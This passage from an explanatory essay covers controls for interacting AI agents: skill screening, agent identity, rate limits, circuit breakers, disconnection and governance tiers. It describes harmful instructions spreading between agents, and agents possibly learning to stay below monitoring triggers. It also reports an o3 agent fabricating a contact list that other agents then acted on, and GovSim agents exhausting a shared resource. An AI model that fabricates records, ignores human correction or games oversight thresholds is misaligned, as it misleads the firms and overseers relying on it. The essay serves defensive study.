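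The measured accuracy may also be too high. Lonsdale objects that assessors often test a screen on plants they already know to be weeds, and that the test samples include unusually many extreme cases. A company that tests its scanner on well-known malicious skills would make the same mistake. Lonsdale also notes that invasions depend on the new environment and on chance, while the screen's questions are mostly about the plant. For tools, the environment is the firm's own systems. A skill that reads invoices may be harmless at the retailer but dangerous at a pharmacy where it can also open patient records, so each firm needs its own score for it.

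### Identity and authority at the boundary

After an agent passes the screen, the firm still has to control what it can do. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity and linking it to a person or organisation responsible for the agent. Without that link, limits on individual agents are easy to evade. Security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 agents each. The freight company therefore has to limit how many lorries each customer can hold. If it only limited each agent to one lorry, a customer with 88 agents could hold its whole fleet of forty.

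Some agents can already be identified. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment service in Australia that lets shops and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase. Reid and colleagues report that outside such networks, the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Credentials are also hard to cancel when no central provider can alert everyone who might accept them. Current systems instead make them expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

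Knowing who sent a message helps a firm assign blame and apply limits, but it doesn't make the message safe. The Christmas Tree EXEC, for example, usually arrived from someone the recipient knew.

Firms also need to check an agent's authority when it makes a commitment. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer cannot cancel the deal alone because the seller is a separate organisation. Two safeguards from ordinary business practice would have helped: a second check before the purchase would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to correct it.

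### Rate limits and adjustable permeability

Limiting how often agents interact can slow contagion, but it stops it only if affected agents also recover. Suppose an affected agent has a 50% chance of affecting each agent it meets, and its operator resets it every day. At four meetings a day, it causes two new cases on average before it is reset. A limit of one meeting a day reduces this average to half a case, and the outbreak dies out. Without the resets, the limit only delays the spread, because the agent stays affected and has the other meetings later.

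The shared service, rather than each firm, has to enforce such limits. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted it quickly even though they could have sustained it. This is direct evidence that agents do not reliably restrain themselves, and a firm that restrains only its own agents leaves more for other firms' agents to take.

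Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as something to design. They suggest that high-risk sectors might first test agents in a sealed environment. They also propose a separate currency for agents, with rules and some human oversight for converting it to ordinary money. For example, the retailer's agents could trade in credits and convert at most $5,000 worth a day. If two agents got into a loop and kept raising a price, the retailer could lose many credits but no more than $5,000 in cash a day.

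The proposal draws on community currencies rather than on experiments with agents, and it would insulate only the flow of money. Harmful instructions can spread without any payment, and an agent can reserve forty lorries without spending anything if reservations are free. Operators would therefore need separate controls for money, messages and workload, preferably in each direction. Setting these controls as low as possible is not always safest, because some linking can reduce cascades of overload.

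### Detecting and correcting faults

Once firms' systems are connected, each firm sees only its own part of the whole. Reid and colleagues recommend shared monitoring, along with logs that each firm signs so that others can tell if someone alters them later. Such logs would let an investigator follow an order from the retailer's agent to the supplier's and on to the freight company.

Identifying an error does not always stop agents from acting on it. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several developers share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and the Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although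 people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

The organisers eventually banned o3 after months of similar fabrications. This is one case with older models, but it suggests that operators need to correct the shared record as well as the agents. The error spread even though the group already ran on models from different companies.

### Automatic circuit breakers

People may notice a fast-moving problem too late. A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, American stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day.

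*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for agent economies. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first response would be local, such as higher transaction fees or a rate limit on the fastest agents. The most severe response would pause all non-essential agent activity until somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

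If a harmful instruction doubles its followers every minute, as in the earlier comparison with worms, a breaker that triggers at 100 affected agents and takes two minutes to work would stop the spread at about 400. But if the breaker checks once a minute and gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, it will also trigger by mistake about 1.4 times a day. A brief rate limit at that frequency is tolerable, while a complete halt would make the connection nearly useless. False alarms are therefore a good reason to start with a mild response and require stronger evidence for a severe one.

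Breakers can also interrupt harm that safeguards on individual agents miss. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that agents can spread harm while working correctly. If a compromised agent posts a false price, others may trade on it and move the market further, even though nobody has altered their instructions. A filter that looks for malicious commands would not flag those agents, but a limit on the market itself could still interrupt the trading.

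The evidence for circuit breakers comes mainly from finance, where falling prices give a clear signal. Operators have no equally clear signal of a harmful habit. A badly designed pause could also make an overload worse if agents respond by repeating their requests. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping the triggers secret so agents can't learn to stay just below them. The firms involved would still need to know what their agents should do during a pause.

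### Disconnection and recovery

Stopping agents or erasing their messages can end an episode without changing what caused it. In OpenAI's test, new message boards appeared within days after the company erased the old notes.

Disconnecting can also cause harm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "agent exit risks" among the dangers of interacting systems. If the retailer has removed its old ordering system, cutting the link to the supplier also stops its deliveries. The sites that disconnected in 1988 protected their machines but had more trouble getting repair instructions. Two connected firms therefore need a way to contact each other that does not depend on their agents.

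Firms can practise for emergencies. Reid and colleagues recommend tests that introduce faults such as missing agents, delayed replies and corrupted messages. The retailer could also disconnect the supplier for an hour at a quiet time and see which orders fail. Engineers have long tested other software this way, without having to predict every fault.

When an agent is switched off, other agents that it launched may keep running. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shutdown signal should pass to all of them and that each should have a time limit in case the signal fails. The firms then have to clean shared records and return their agents to a saved state from before the problem. If a harmful instruction entered on Monday and the retailer finds it on Friday, they could lose four days of work. Labels that record where each piece of data came from could narrow the search, provided agents keep the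 labels when they rewrite the text. A small trial before full reconnection would show whether the instruction is still spreading.

### Who is able to act

Many of these measures need more than one firm to carry them out. Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers, based on the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent and can apply all the measures itself. Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree on rules or accept those of a platform. In *open environments*, agents interact with unfamiliar agents and there is no central authority. The table shows what changes in the second and third tiers, and how far people have tried each measure on agents.

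| Measure | Experience with AI agents | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial contact | Laboratory populations | Members can require joint tests | A firm can simulate partners |
| Risk screening | Scanners for skills; the scoring model comes from plant imports | A platform or each member can screen | Each firm screens for itself |
| Agent identity | Some commercial payments | Members can share a registry | No widely trusted issuer |
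| Separate currency | Proposal only | Members can agree on exchange rules | No authority can require one |
| Circuit breakers | Mainly borrowed from finance | The platform can pause activity | No operator can halt a cascade across platforms |
| Disconnection | Used in incidents in 2026 | A platform can suspend a member | Each firm can cut only its own links |

A firm may be in a less governed tier than it thinks. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer-service system designed for people changes tier as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it. Similarly, the retailer's and supplier's agents might read notes that strangers left in the freight company's booking form. Even an excellent contract between the two firms does not cover those strangers, so the firms should treat the notes as untrusted.

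Those with the power to intervene may also have no reason to. A retailer wants to stop agents that damage its database, but suppliers whose agents together keep prices high make more money if nobody intervenes. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the shared framework require monitoring for collusion and do some of it itself. This works best if the platform does not also profit from the high prices, for instance through a commission on sales.

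In open environments, a firm has two main options besides staying out. It can give its agents narrow tasks and few tools, which makes them less dangerous but also less useful. Or it can let them do more but have them deal mainly with agents that follow voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider the infrastructure for the second option largely immature. Even if several operators agreed that a cascade had to stop, it is unclear what legal protection any of them would have for interrupting everyone else's business.

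### Research funding and standards

Google DeepMind announced a funding call in June 2026 that addresses several of these gaps. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org. The call has four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, stronger systems for identity, reputation and commitment, and ways to monitor and control deployed populations. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce the recipients in autumn. The programme offers up to $10 million worldwide, which can pay for experiments and prototypes but probably not for permanently running a global identity service.

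Reid and colleagues list guidance published before their August report, most of which concerns organisations that run their own agents. It includes a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires a log of the full chain of agents' actions. The August report offers controls for each organisation to choose from. For policymakers, it identifies the gaps that no firm can close alone but does not recommend particular laws.
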